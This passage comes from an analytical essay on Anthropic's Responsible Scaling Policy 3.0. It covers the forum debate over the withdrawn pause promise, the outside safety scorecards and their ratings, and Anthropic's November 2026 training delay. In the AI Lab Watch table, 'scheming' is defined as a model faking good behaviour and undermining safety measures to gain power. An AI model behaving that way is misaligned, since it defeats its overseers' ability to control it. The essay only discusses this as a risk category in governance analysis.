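By that standard, Anthropic could have spoken earlier. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whose comments Mowshowitz reproduces, said that staff could follow early discussions of something like version 3.0 from January 2025, and that drafts were widely visible inside the company for at least three months before publication. In May 2025, Anthropic still told the public that the RSP was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. A company can't announce every internal proposal, and Mowshowitz had confirmation that the board approved this one only "very recently". Still, for about a year outsiders judged Anthropic by a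 promise that its main adviser on the policy was trying to remove.

### GovAI's mixed verdict

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis but were speaking for themselves, were rather negative about the policy at first, but less so as they studied it. They worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They thought a pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, and they didn't expect a report that admitted high risk but justified deployment anyway to have the same effect. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they considered this a smaller loss than many others did.

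Williams and Freund saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause when necessary, which it believed would make it lose its lead. It could keep the promise and use the competitor clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third option because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company wouldn't follow.

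They also valued the new documents, especially because Risk Reports cover models that Anthropic uses only internally. But Anthropic still set its own goals, judged its own progress and decided what to redact. They thought it could have promised more without giving up much, for example by guaranteeing a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or requiring the board to approve the release of very capable models. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's, and some might now weaken their own without adding transparency. Whether the change would do more good than harm depended on how Anthropic carried it out and how those companies responded.

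This is a sensible assessment of the choice Anthropic faced in 2026. But it leaves open whether the company should have made the promise, or let people believe in it for so long, and those questions caused most of the anger on LessWrong.

### Was a promise broken?

Mowshowitz quotes an observer who noticed that critics of version 3.0 mostly talked about promises and duties, while its defenders talked about consequences. Habryka answered that both could be right. He thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic should abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account for breaking its word. The argument covered what Anthropic had written, what its employees had told people, and what those people could reasonably expect.

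In the first version of the policy, Anthropic explicitly committed to stop scaling, or hold back new models, whenever it couldn't comply with the safety procedures for the relevant ASL. Mowshowitz reproduces the passage, which was in bold type. Anthropic also reserved the right to amend the policy with the board's approval. From October 2024, the competitor clause, in a footnote, gave it a further exception.

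Karnofsky called these commitments "implied". He wrote that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself, and that the company was responsible for this. But Anthropic's own description of the old policy is stronger. In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic says it had committed to reducing the risk from its models "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This description isn't quite accurate for versions 2.0 to 2.2, because of the footnote, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that readers had imagined a unilateral promise.

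Anthropic therefore did promise to pause, but in a document that it could change. Withdrawing the promise did not violate the policy then in force, because the board approved the change and Anthropic had not declared that any model required the safeguards it couldn't build.

Habryka said that Anthropic employees had told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the RSP bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. The subject came up because he suspected Anthropic of breaking an earlier promise not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Employees disputed that promise, he said, but told him that the RSP was a real commitment and that he should hold the company to it. Some said they would revise the policy as they learned more, but none told him that it applied only if other companies adopted something similar.

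Most of those conversations were private, so Habryka offered a public example. A critic had written that the RSP didn't make clear when Anthropic "would actually pause". Hubinger replied that the conditions under which the company committed to pausing were very clear, quoted the passage in bold, and complained of "exceedingly lazy takes". According to Habryka, Hatfield-Dodds marked his agreement with this reply.

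In 2026 Hubinger said that Habryka had misread the exchange. Hubinger said he had been disputing a claim that the text was unclear, and hadn't said that Anthropic would never change it. Habryka replied that the most important condition had been missing all along, which was whether Anthropic's leaders would still think a pause was a good idea when the time came, and that if they didn't, they could rewrite the policy.

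Habryka illustrated this with LessWrong's privacy policy. Suppose a user worries that the site will share private messages with outsiders, and Habryka replies that the policy clearly commits LessWrong never to do so. A week later he amends the policy, as one of its clauses allows, and shares the messages. When the user objects, he says he was only describing the policy as it stood at the time. Habryka thought nobody would accept this excuse.

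The analogy is a good match for what people normally mean by "commit", but a less exact one for the harm. The user has already handed over the messages and can't get them back, whereas someone who trusted the RSP may or may not have acted on that trust.

Hubinger's reading of the exchange is defensible if one looks only at the claim he was answering, but the critic had asked when Anthropic would *actually* pause, and a reader could easily have taken Hubinger's rebuke as an assurance that it would. He probably believed this himself, since he had predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would force a pause. He and Habryka set up the prediction market on that question without an exception for changes to the policy, so it tested what Anthropic would do and not just what its policy said. The market's fall to about 0% shows that Hubinger's forecast was wrong, but it can't show what anyone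 had promised.

Thomas provided better evidence. He thought Habryka had taken Hubinger's comment out of context, but agreed with the broader charge. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024, much of the first policy's text and many employees' statements had presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than version 3.0 reflected. He called this poor judgement that deserved criticism, and included himself among those who had acted poorly. He also thought version 3.0 was an improvement, so he had little reason to exaggerate. His account and Habryka's testimony are enough to conclude that some employees presented the policy as much more binding than it turned out to be. They don't show that those employees were lying, or that Anthropic told them to say it.

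Karnofsky and aysja disagreed about what people could reasonably have expected of the RSP. Karnofsky said he had always regarded the first version as a first draft. He said his other major projects had changed almost beyond recognition, and he would never have agreed that only the details of this one would change. aysja replied that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the if-then commitments, which many saw as the whole point. aysja also distinguished between a project that departs from its original vision and one that makes safety commitments and then drops them.

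aysja also said that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this, but was surprised by how few "tangible specifics" he had seen about who promised what and who relied on it. Hubinger's comment was almost the only example anyone had shown him. He couldn't recall encountering such a promise himself, although he had been at the company for only about a year.

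Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, put a more specific version of the charge to Thomas. He said that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to strict regulation. He suspected that the commitments had also helped the company raise money from investors concerned about safety. Thomas expected that Anthropic or its staff had sometimes dismissed critics this way, and agreed that the RSP had helped somewhat with recruitment, though less than talk of not pushing the frontier. He disputed the point about regulation because he thought the commitments were meant to make regulation more likely, and he declined to discuss fundraising.

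That answers part of Karnofsky's request. An employee has confirmed that the policy helped with recruitment, but nobody in these discussions named a person who took a job, made an investment or dropped a campaign because of the promise to pause. It is plausible that many people relied on the promise, but there is little public evidence that they did.

What people could reasonably expect also depends on when they learned about the policy. Anyone who read the first version should have expected the tests, deadlines and thresholds to change. But Anthropic had said that most updates would be small, and it allowed an exception to its safeguards only in an extreme emergency, so a reader in 2023 could reasonably expect it to keep the central promise, or at least to need an exceptional reason for dropping it. After October 2024, careful readers could find a warning in the footnotes, but someone who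 instead asked an employee, and heard that the company had bound itself to the mast, got no such warning.

Some people never believed the promise. Yudkowsky said he had never had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy, and Habryka had long predicted that Anthropic would change its security requirements before it had to meet them. Their scepticism proved correct, but it doesn't excuse Anthropic for withdrawing the promise.

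The participants still disagreed about what to call the promises in version 3.0. Thomas suggested that Anthropic was "committed to" them under the current policy, which is accurate if everyone understands that the policy may change. Mowshowitz and Habryka wanted the company to say it "intends" to do these things. Habryka argued that if Anthropic missed one of its new goals and he accused it of breaking a commitment, its employees would point to Karnofsky's post and tell him the goal had never been a commitment.

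## Outside trackers and what they took from the forums

Whether Anthropic writes "commits" or "intends" also affects how outsiders score it. SaferAI, the organisation Campos founded, gives a company less credit for writing that it "may consider" a measure than for writing that it will take the measure.

Three scorecards have covered Anthropic for more than a year: SaferAI's ratings, Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Two other projects track company policies without grading them. METR compares the policies' common elements, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, logs changes to the policies.

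Two of the three scorecards are still active. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026, the same month the index came out. AI Lab Watch has had no updates since September 2025, when Stein-Perlman posted that he was no longer maintaining it.

### How the scorecards work

Stein-Perlman started AI Lab Watch alone and described it in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024) as unfunded and unaffiliated with any organisation. He listed actions that AI companies could take to improve safety, then used public information to judge which of them each company was taking. By July 2025, the site had seven categories of actions, weighted by how important each category was for safety at the time and how much it revealed about a company (AI Lab Watch, 2025). He called the weights and many of the scores "largely judgment calls".

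SaferAI scores only what companies write in their policies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) checked the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, for example as a number of deaths. A policy gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 50% if it covers it moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% if it couldn't be better.

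The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, which cover identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The researchers chose the weights within each group. In a table of such criteria that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in July, covering the known risks counted for half of a subgroup, which made up 40% of risk identification. That criterion therefore counted for 5% of the total (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25).

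The AI Safety Index covers much more than policies. For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies. It used company documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey that Anthropic and four other companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in whichever of the six domains they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the domains. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

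### Anthropic's scores

Anthropic has usually ranked first, but never with a good score. In the first Safety Index, it got a C and the other five companies got D+ or lower, according to *AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a DeepLearning.AI forum post that quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum.

| Scorecard | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Index, 2024 | C | D+ or lower | D+ or lower | F | D+ or lower |
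| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | 27% | 17% | 21% | 5% | 3% |
| SaferAI, 2025 paper | 34% | 33% | 20% | 21% | 16% |
| Safety Index, winter 2025 | C+ | C+ | C | D | D |
| Safety Index, July 2026 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |

The numbers in the last row are grade-point averages, on a scale where a C+ starts at 2.3 and a B- at 2.7. Anthropic narrowly missed a B-, and OpenAI narrowly missed a C+.

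SaferAI reportedly lowered Anthropic's rating from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5 (44% to 38%) after the October 2024 rewrite. Its main complaint was that version 2.0 described Anthropic's aims but left out the specific tests and safeguards. The later score of 34% isn't directly comparable, because in 2024 SaferAI also gave companies credit for system cards and published research, while Stelling and colleagues later scored only the policies themselves. That change could explain some of the apparent drop from 38% to 34%.

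### Why first place can mean 27%

The scorecards compare each company with a fixed standard, so a company gets no extra marks for being ahead of its competitors. The figures from AI Lab Watch show where Anthropic's 27% came from. The points in the last column are each category's score multiplied by its weight.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic's score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 11.9 |
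| Preventing scheming | 21% | 3% | 0.6 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 9.5 |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 1.4 |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 0.4 |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 35% | 2.8 |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 0.8 |

"Scheming" here means that a model fakes good behaviour and undermines safety measures to gain power. Anthropic earned more than three quarters of its points from testing its models and research. It got only 2.4 points from scheming, misuse and extreme security, which together made up 45% of the weight. Google DeepMind did slightly better on scheming and security, but still scored only 8% and 5%.

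Readers disagreed about whether such numbers were useful when Stein-Perlman (2025) announced a rewritten version of the site in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*. He admitted that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why, in that case, it had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they conveyed a lot of real information and that he knew of no better design. Habryka thought they helped readers find where companies differed most. Another reader called the percentages silly and asked what 37% or 50% meant. That comment drew many disagreement votes, but nobody answered the question.

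The 27% is the share of Stein-Perlman's weighted list that he thought Anthropic was doing. It is not an estimate of how safe the company is or how much risk it has removed, so it is more useful for comparing companies than for judging any one of them.

SaferAI's standard is deliberately demanding because it comes from industries, such as nuclear power and aviation, that have managed risk for decades. A company that matched its best peer on every criterion would score only 51%. Anthropic scored 49% for governance, helped by its protections for staff who report violations (90%) and by its Long-Term Benefit Trust (75%), and 21% for risk analysis. No company reached even 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, a weakness Campos had complained about in 2023.

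Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They suspect companies could adopt better governance now, since banks and nuclear operators already have risk committees and internal auditors. But they think good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. If so, a low score for governance is a stronger criticism of a company than a low score for risk analysis.

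### Scoring words and scoring conduct

SaferAI scores Meta (21%) just above Google DeepMind (20%), while AI Lab Watch scored DeepMind far higher, at 21% to Meta's 5%. Meta did better with SaferAI because it had described specific threat scenarios in its policy and committed to more detailed monitoring after release, whereas DeepMind relied on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". At AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman gave more weight to what companies did, such as testing models and publishing safety research.

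A score based on text can overrate a company that breaks its promises. xAI promised in its policy to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. Such a score can also underrate a company that does good work but writes little down. And it doesn't measure whether a threshold is any good. A company could get full marks for a clearly defined threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model.

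SaferAI also discloses a conflict of interest. It helped write the policy of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and then ranked that policy third, ahead of Meta's and DeepMind's. SaferAI publishes its reasoning and the relevant quotations for every score, so readers can check whether any are too generous. Readers can't check the Safety Index this way because its reviewers' individual grades are secret.

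Scoring conduct is limited in a different way, because outsiders see so little of it. The Future of Life Institute can't verify what companies report about themselves and has to assume it is true. It doesn't try to assess how much they invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose this. Neither approach could settle Habryka's accusation that Anthropic wasn't meeting its own security standard, because SaferAI would score the standard as written and the index's reviewers would lack the evidence.

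### From forum threads to scorecards

AI Lab Watch had the closest ties to the forums. Stein-Perlman was already a regular there. One EA Forum reader of *Introducing AI Lab Watch* remarked that people had discussed such a site for a while but nobody had taken the trouble to make one. Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, designed the 2025 version. Stein-Perlman also kept a list of companies' promises, which didn't affect the scores, and in *AI companies' commitments* he asked EA Forum readers to tell him about any he had missed.

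His scorecard also influenced how he argued on the forums. In the thread under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, he wanted clearer commitments partly "for lab-comparison purposes".

It is harder to show that readers' comments changed the scores. One LessWrong user complained in 2024 that the deployment category seemed to penalise companies for releasing model weights openly. The 2025 scorecard had no deployment category, but Stein-Perlman had redone all the content by then, so he may have dropped the category for other reasons.

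Campos is the main link between the forums and SaferAI. He co-wrote the 2025 paper, and its criteria come from a risk management framework that he and others published that year. The criteria include several things he had asked for in a 2023 LessWrong essay, such as an explicit level of acceptable risk and a search for unknown dangers. The essay may not have been their source, because both it and the framework draw on methods that other industries had used for decades.

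Stelling and colleagues also warn that unexplained changes to a policy are especially worrying near a major release, and they directly cite Lovely for an example, almost certainly the 2025 article about the missing definition of ASL-4. The EA Forum only carried a copy of that article, so it helped circulate the discovery but didn't originate it.

They also cite AI Lab Watch for the finding that Grok 4's results in cybersecurity tests exceeded thresholds that xAI had included in an earlier draft of its policy but removed from the final version. Stein-Perlman's broader criticism of that policy did start on LessWrong. He told subscribers to the *AI Lab Watch* newsletter that he had published it on LessWrong a week before sending it to them.

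Sometimes the forums checked a tracker's work. In the October 2024 thread, someone passed on a claim by SaferAI's Henry Papadatos that version 2.0 was weaker and vaguer than version 1.0, and asked what others thought. A reply went through it point by point:

- The bar for dangerous AI research ability was much higher, so the policy was weaker there.
- The ASL-3 deployment standard was somewhat weaker.
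- The weapons threshold wasn't really weaker.
- The ASL-3 security standard wasn't weaker, though both versions were quite vague.
- The new policy was vaguer overall, but the old one had never really had "precisely defined capability thresholds and mitigation measures".

This is a more careful verdict than a cut from 2.2 to 1.9 can express.

The Safety Index gets much of its forum material second-hand. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's criteria and evidence to assess company policies, although its own reviewers do the grading. For existential safety, it uses AI Lab Watch's record of each company's research and adds papers published since Stein-Perlman stopped updating it. Anthropic's first places on three scorecards are therefore not independent findings.

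Any more direct influence of the forums on the index is speculation. Its reviewers criticised version 3.0 in terms familiar to LessWrong users, but they could have reached the same view by reading the policy. METR posted its original account of RSPs on LessWrong, but this doesn't show that forum threads shaped its later comparison of policies. A link between the forums and the Midas Project's logs is also unproven.

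### How the trackers treated version 3.0

AI Lab Watch had been inactive for five months when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. SaferAI's 34% applies to version 2.2, so it doesn't reflect the change either. Stelling and colleagues added a comment on version 3.0, contrasting it with other companies' unexplained changes. They thought Anthropic's extensive public reasoning showed that companies could be more open about such revisions. But by their standard, a policy should commit the company to pause if it can't put the required controls in place, so version 3.0 ought to lose marks on that point.

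The Safety Index reviewers were harsher. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the Future of Life Institute recommended that the company reverse it. The institute also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned similar pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented these retreats as bigger news than the index's rankings.

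GovAI's analysts had feared that other companies would follow Anthropic, but the index doesn't show that they did. Stelling and colleagues had already found policies older than version 3.0 in which several companies measured their risk relative to competitors.

Despite the criticism, Anthropic's policy got a B-, the best grade any company received for its safety framework. Reviewers liked its detailed definitions and thresholds, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the plans for outside review. This grade had a limited effect on Anthropic's overall score, because safety frameworks are one of six equally weighted domains. An F for the policy, with the other grades unchanged, would have lowered Anthropic's average from 2.66 to about 2.2. That would have been a C, slightly behind OpenAI and ahead of DeepMind.

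The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grade also leaves out much of what Anthropic has done since. One reviewer said the company had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". METR had reviewed some of Anthropic's reports by then, but it didn't get employee-like access until the autumn.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wanted companies to compete on the content of their risk reports rather than the wording of their policies. This would correct a problem with scores like SaferAI's, under which a company gets credit for promising to publish its risk assessments whether or not they are any good. Under Karnofsky's approach, a company that admitted an alarming result could do better than one that wrote an impressive policy and then disclosed little.

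But somebody would have to judge the reports, and the scorecards are mostly based on public documents. METR could find the weaknesses in Anthropic's February 2026 report partly because it had seen passages that the public hadn't. Without such access, the longest or most candid-sounding report might get the best score.

Wording also matters more now because California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it isn't yet clear what would count as a violation. A firm promise would be easier to enforce than a vague one, which gives companies a reason to avoid the firm language that SaferAI rewards.

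## What the policy did to trust in Anthropic

Scorecards grade what Anthropic has written and done, but forum writers more often use the same record to guess how the company would behave when nobody can check, or when acting safely would be very expensive. They mostly consider how much the company gives up for safety. A company that gives up money or time probably means what it says, whereas nearly any company will keep a promise that requires no sacrifice.

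Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic keeps its word under pressure. If a reliable company would keep an easy promise 99% of the time and an unreliable company 95% of the time, seeing Anthropic keep it raises the reader's estimate to only 51%. If a reliable company would keep a hard promise 80% of the time and an unreliable company 20% of the time, seeing Anthropic keep it raises the estimate to 80%.

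The ASL-3 safeguards were fairly good evidence by this standard, because they took a lot of staff time and annoyed some customers. A long pause would have been much better evidence, but Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before having to keep it.

Anthropic said from the start that it would revise the policy, so a revision isn't a bad sign in itself. Readers lose trust when a change comes just before the old rule would have constrained the company, or when Anthropic leaves the change out of the announcement.

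Some readers were already suspicious when the policy was new. They had understood Anthropic to be promising not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities, but in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which advanced it. That month, Hubinger described a different strategy, in which the company would write adequate commitments and then "scale and deploy only within the confines of the RSP". One LessWrong commenter objected that Anthropic shouldn't benefit from a vague assurance and then face no consequences for abandoning it. Another, who had since joined Anthropic, said they had never had the impression that it would stay behind the frontier. For the people who felt misled, the RSP was a second chance for Anthropic, this time with written commitments they could check.

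### Samin's charges and the texts

Mikhail Samin, who campaigns on AI risk, made the longest case against the company in *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy*, posted on 28 November 2025. Much of the post covers topics that have little to do with the RSP, such as secret non-disparagement agreements, lobbying, investors and the weakness of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But one part accuses Anthropic of quietly walking back the policy and makes three charges that readers can check.

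One correct claim is that Anthropic removed its promise to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause, and did not mention the removal in an announcement or a changelog.

Samin also says that version 2.0 removed the promise to define each ASL before training models at the level below, and that Anthropic later attributed the removal to version 2.1. This is only partly right, because Anthropic weakened the promise in version 2.0 and dropped the rest in version 2.1. Anthropic's account was therefore incomplete.

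The last of these charges concerns the May 2025 footnote about insiders. Samin describes the change accurately, and its timing was as convenient as the post suggests. But Anthropic explained the change in the changelog, so it wasn't hidden the way the financial promise was.

Samin concluded that Anthropic used the RSP more as a communication tool than as a set of rules it would follow when they were inconvenient. Anonymous sources familiar with the leadership's thinking had told Samin that the letter of the policy was irrelevant to Anthropic's decisions. Karnofsky's account of the jailbreak defences contradicts them, since it says many teams did unwelcome work because the policy called for it. The sources' claim fits better where the policy demanded something Anthropic couldn't or didn't want to deliver, because Anthropic then tended to change the text.

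Critics also doubt that Anthropic wanted policies like its own to become law. Amodei had told *Time* magazine that he hoped the RSP would eventually inspire binding regulation. Yet when California was considering SB 1047, Anthropic opposed letting the state enforce a standard for companies' safety plans before any harm occurred. It argued that its own policy was less than a year old and that applying it to a first product launch had "uncovered many ambiguities". In its final letter on the bill, Anthropic nevertheless listed mandatory safety plans among the benefits. Samin, citing unnamed European policymakers and nonprofits, adds that Anthropic's representatives opposed mandatory RSPs in private meetings in Europe.

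Anthropic's argument about ambiguities was honest, as its review of the policy's first year later showed. But supporters had defended voluntary RSPs by saying that governments would soon require them, so it was reasonable to trust Anthropic less when it resisted one of the first attempts to require them.

### "A miasma of distrust"

The most substantial reply on LessWrong came from a commenter who agreed that Anthropic had done "various shady things" and thought it useful to collect them. But they objected to the verdict of "untrustworthy" because the post didn't say whether it meant less trustworthy than other AI companies, than companies in general or than a decent person. They wanted a few well-supported claims that Anthropic had violated a clear and desirable standard, and thought criticism like Samin's mostly created "a miasma of distrust between Anthropic and LessWrong". The commenter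 disclosed that about two thirds of their net worth was in OpenAI shares.

When Samin asked for examples of unfair statements, the commenter listed six that were hard to tell apart from guesses, including that Anthropic was "basically just as focused" as OpenAI on commercial products. The commenter did not use any of the six to dispute Samin's account of how the policy's text had changed. The objection is therefore much stronger against the headline than against the part about the RSP, where Samin applied Anthropic's own standards and anyone could compare the versions.

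Another commenter thought the argument about Samin's motives missed the point. They said Anthropic had made explicit statements and then violated them, and readers needed to know whether it would keep future commitments when it had an incentive not to. The commenter with OpenAI shares was undecided. They thought outsiders underestimated how easily busy, broadly trustworthy leaders could let a few things slip, but also that the community had historically trusted the companies too quickly.

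Samin's post also suggested questions for Anthropic's staff to ask themselves and their leaders, such as whether the leadership would keep its promises if that meant falling behind in the race, and whether it would draw attention to the promises it dropped. Less than three months later, in Version 3.0, Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause, largely because of competitors, as Samin had feared. But the company was more open about the change than the post would have led readers to expect. It published its reasons, and Karnofsky explained the change at length on the forums, which is more than Anthropic had done in October 2024.

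### Trusting the leaders but not their judgement

In *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* (2025), the LessWrong moderator Raemon thought people in AI safety trusted Anthropic more than made sense. But after years of arguing with its employees, Raemon also believed its leaders were "reasonably earnestly trying to do good things within their worldview".

Part of that worldview, as Raemon reconstructed it after talking to Thomas, was that a company should make strong commitments only when it is confident they are the right ones. If so, the leaders could have removed the 2023 promise from version 3.0 in good faith, because they had decided it was a mistake. This explanation is kinder to Anthropic than Samin's, but it gives people little reason to rely on the next promise, which would last only until the leaders changed their minds again.

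Raemon's real disagreement was about how hard it will be to align AI that is far more capable than people. Raemon put the chance that this is very hard at 60% or more, and argued that even a 15% chance that it needs a pause of 10 to 30 years would make it "pretty crazy" for Anthropic to be racing. Hatfield-Dodds agreed that a 15% chance would matter that much, but he put it at about 5%, and later at 2% to 5%. He thought alignment might be much more likely to take years of sequential research. Raemon conceded that at 5% it would be unclear how to weigh this danger against that of dictators or terrorists misusing AI.

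Thomas offered a different defence, arguing that nobody has to control an unlimited intelligence straight away. He thought the question was whether an AI with an IQ of 150, so to speak, can help align one at 155, which then helps with one at 160, until AI is capable enough to help stop reckless developers. Raemon found this fairly reasonable but was still worried, partly because an AI that could invent the necessary technology might already be close to dangerous.

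Estimates of how long AI developers might need to slow down or stop affect what a safety policy would have to do to earn someone's trust. Raemon believed Anthropic when it signalled that it might need to slow down for 6 to 12 months, but wished it would say that AI developers might have to stop for more than a decade. Honest leaders might well delay for a few months without a binding rule, but it is much harder to believe that they, their successors and their investors would all accept a ten-year stop without one.

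### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had become convinced companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on the risks could keep up. A month later, someone leaked a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's federal affairs lead, Anthony Cimino, explained that some of the pacing ideas were too new to have been turned into legislative language.

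Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, responded with a list, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), of nine things Anthropic had done that didn't fit its image. Most concern chips, computing deals, the use of Claude in AI research, and the company's dealings with Washington, but two are about the RSP. Calvin wrote that version 3.0 had abandoned the unilateral commitment to slow or stop, and that Anthropic was the first company to add a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, with nothing binding about models used internally.

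The second complaint deserves more attention than the forums have given it. Anthropic wrote the compliance framework to satisfy California's SB 53, which lets the state fine a developer for breaking its own published framework. If the company can put its legally enforceable promises in a separate, thinner document, the RSP can sound more demanding without exposing the company to more fines. That may be ordinary legal caution, but it means readers can't assume that the promises in the RSP are legally enforceable.

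In a long reply to Calvin, Amodei wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size *didn't* get harsh criticism almost every day, and accepted that some of the nine items were mistakes by Anthropic. He defended both items about the policy as necessary for flexibility. His main argument was that the sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety over the past year far outweighed Calvin's list. They included supporting SB 53 when regulation was very unpopular, delaying a model called Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and running strong filters against biological weapons.

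Defending the policy as flexible does little to answer critics who think Anthropic kept too much flexibility, because a promise reassures them only if it rules something out. The list of sacrifices is a better answer. Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic had given up a lot, though he thought other considerations had left it no choice in several cases. But the sacrifices are mostly a reason to trust the company's leaders rather than its policy. The clearest exception is the biological filters, which the RSP required and, by Karnofsky's account, helped get built.

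Mowshowitz didn't think the exchange settled the matter. In his view, Anthropic can be the best available company and still not be good enough.

### What Anthropic paused in November 2026

Amodei's second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, was a better test of the argument that Anthropic would act responsibly without a binding promise. The company had put off pretraining its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

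Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that customers kept the Claude models they already had and that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to safety projects.

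Finally, Anthropic adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and proposed that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

Research on more capable AI continued throughout. Staff could still use existing models for it, and the 14-day rule doesn't stop them from working on the next model by other means.

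*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated the effects with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how AI development might unfold. On LessWrong, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI), or AI far beyond human ability.

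| Waiting period | AI research fully automated | Nearly all office work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60–90) | About 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later |

The delays add up because the rule applies to each new model. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are still fairly short because researchers keep using the best model they're already allowed to, which is only slightly behind the new one. The two sets of figures aren't independent, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are.

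By the same method, the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay could be more useful if Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix its security.

Amodei had set a higher standard in September, when he wrote that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. By Gould and Bostock's estimate, Anthropic's 14-day rule provides about a tenth of a year.

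Lifland called the rule "non-negligible" and welcomed it as practice. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) was nearly speechless at how small it was. He assumed six more generations of Claude before humans lose control, which at 14 days each would give 84 days, and pointed out that Anthropic could stop instead. He was most troubled that Amodei favoured a wait of 60 to 90 days but wouldn't adopt one unless competitors had to as well.

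Anthropic gave the same reason for version 3.0, and the essay repeats the pattern on a larger scale. Ortutay reports that Amodei wants the pace slowed by "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety has improved to match. This is roughly the rule Anthropic applied to itself until February. His position is consistent if such a rule only works when everyone has to follow it, but Anthropic is still asking for a law whose central requirement it decided it couldn't promise to meet alone.

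Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but says in the essay that if Anthropic ever stopped believing it could build AI safely, "we would stop". This promise is also conditional, and because the condition is what the leaders believe, outsiders have no threshold or test result with which to hold them to it.

The new measures have less procedural protection than the RSP's commitments did. Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the RSP, and the company has to publish them. Amodei announced the 14-day wait in an essay, and until Anthropic writes it into the policy, the company could end it without board approval or publication. But he called the wait an experiment from the beginning, so nobody should later be able to say they mistook it for an unbreakable commitment.

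It is also unclear how much the delay cost. The company's shares jumped on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have been reacting to something else, or may have expected a safer model to earn more in the long run. But the delay is weaker evidence of sacrifice if shareholders welcomed it.

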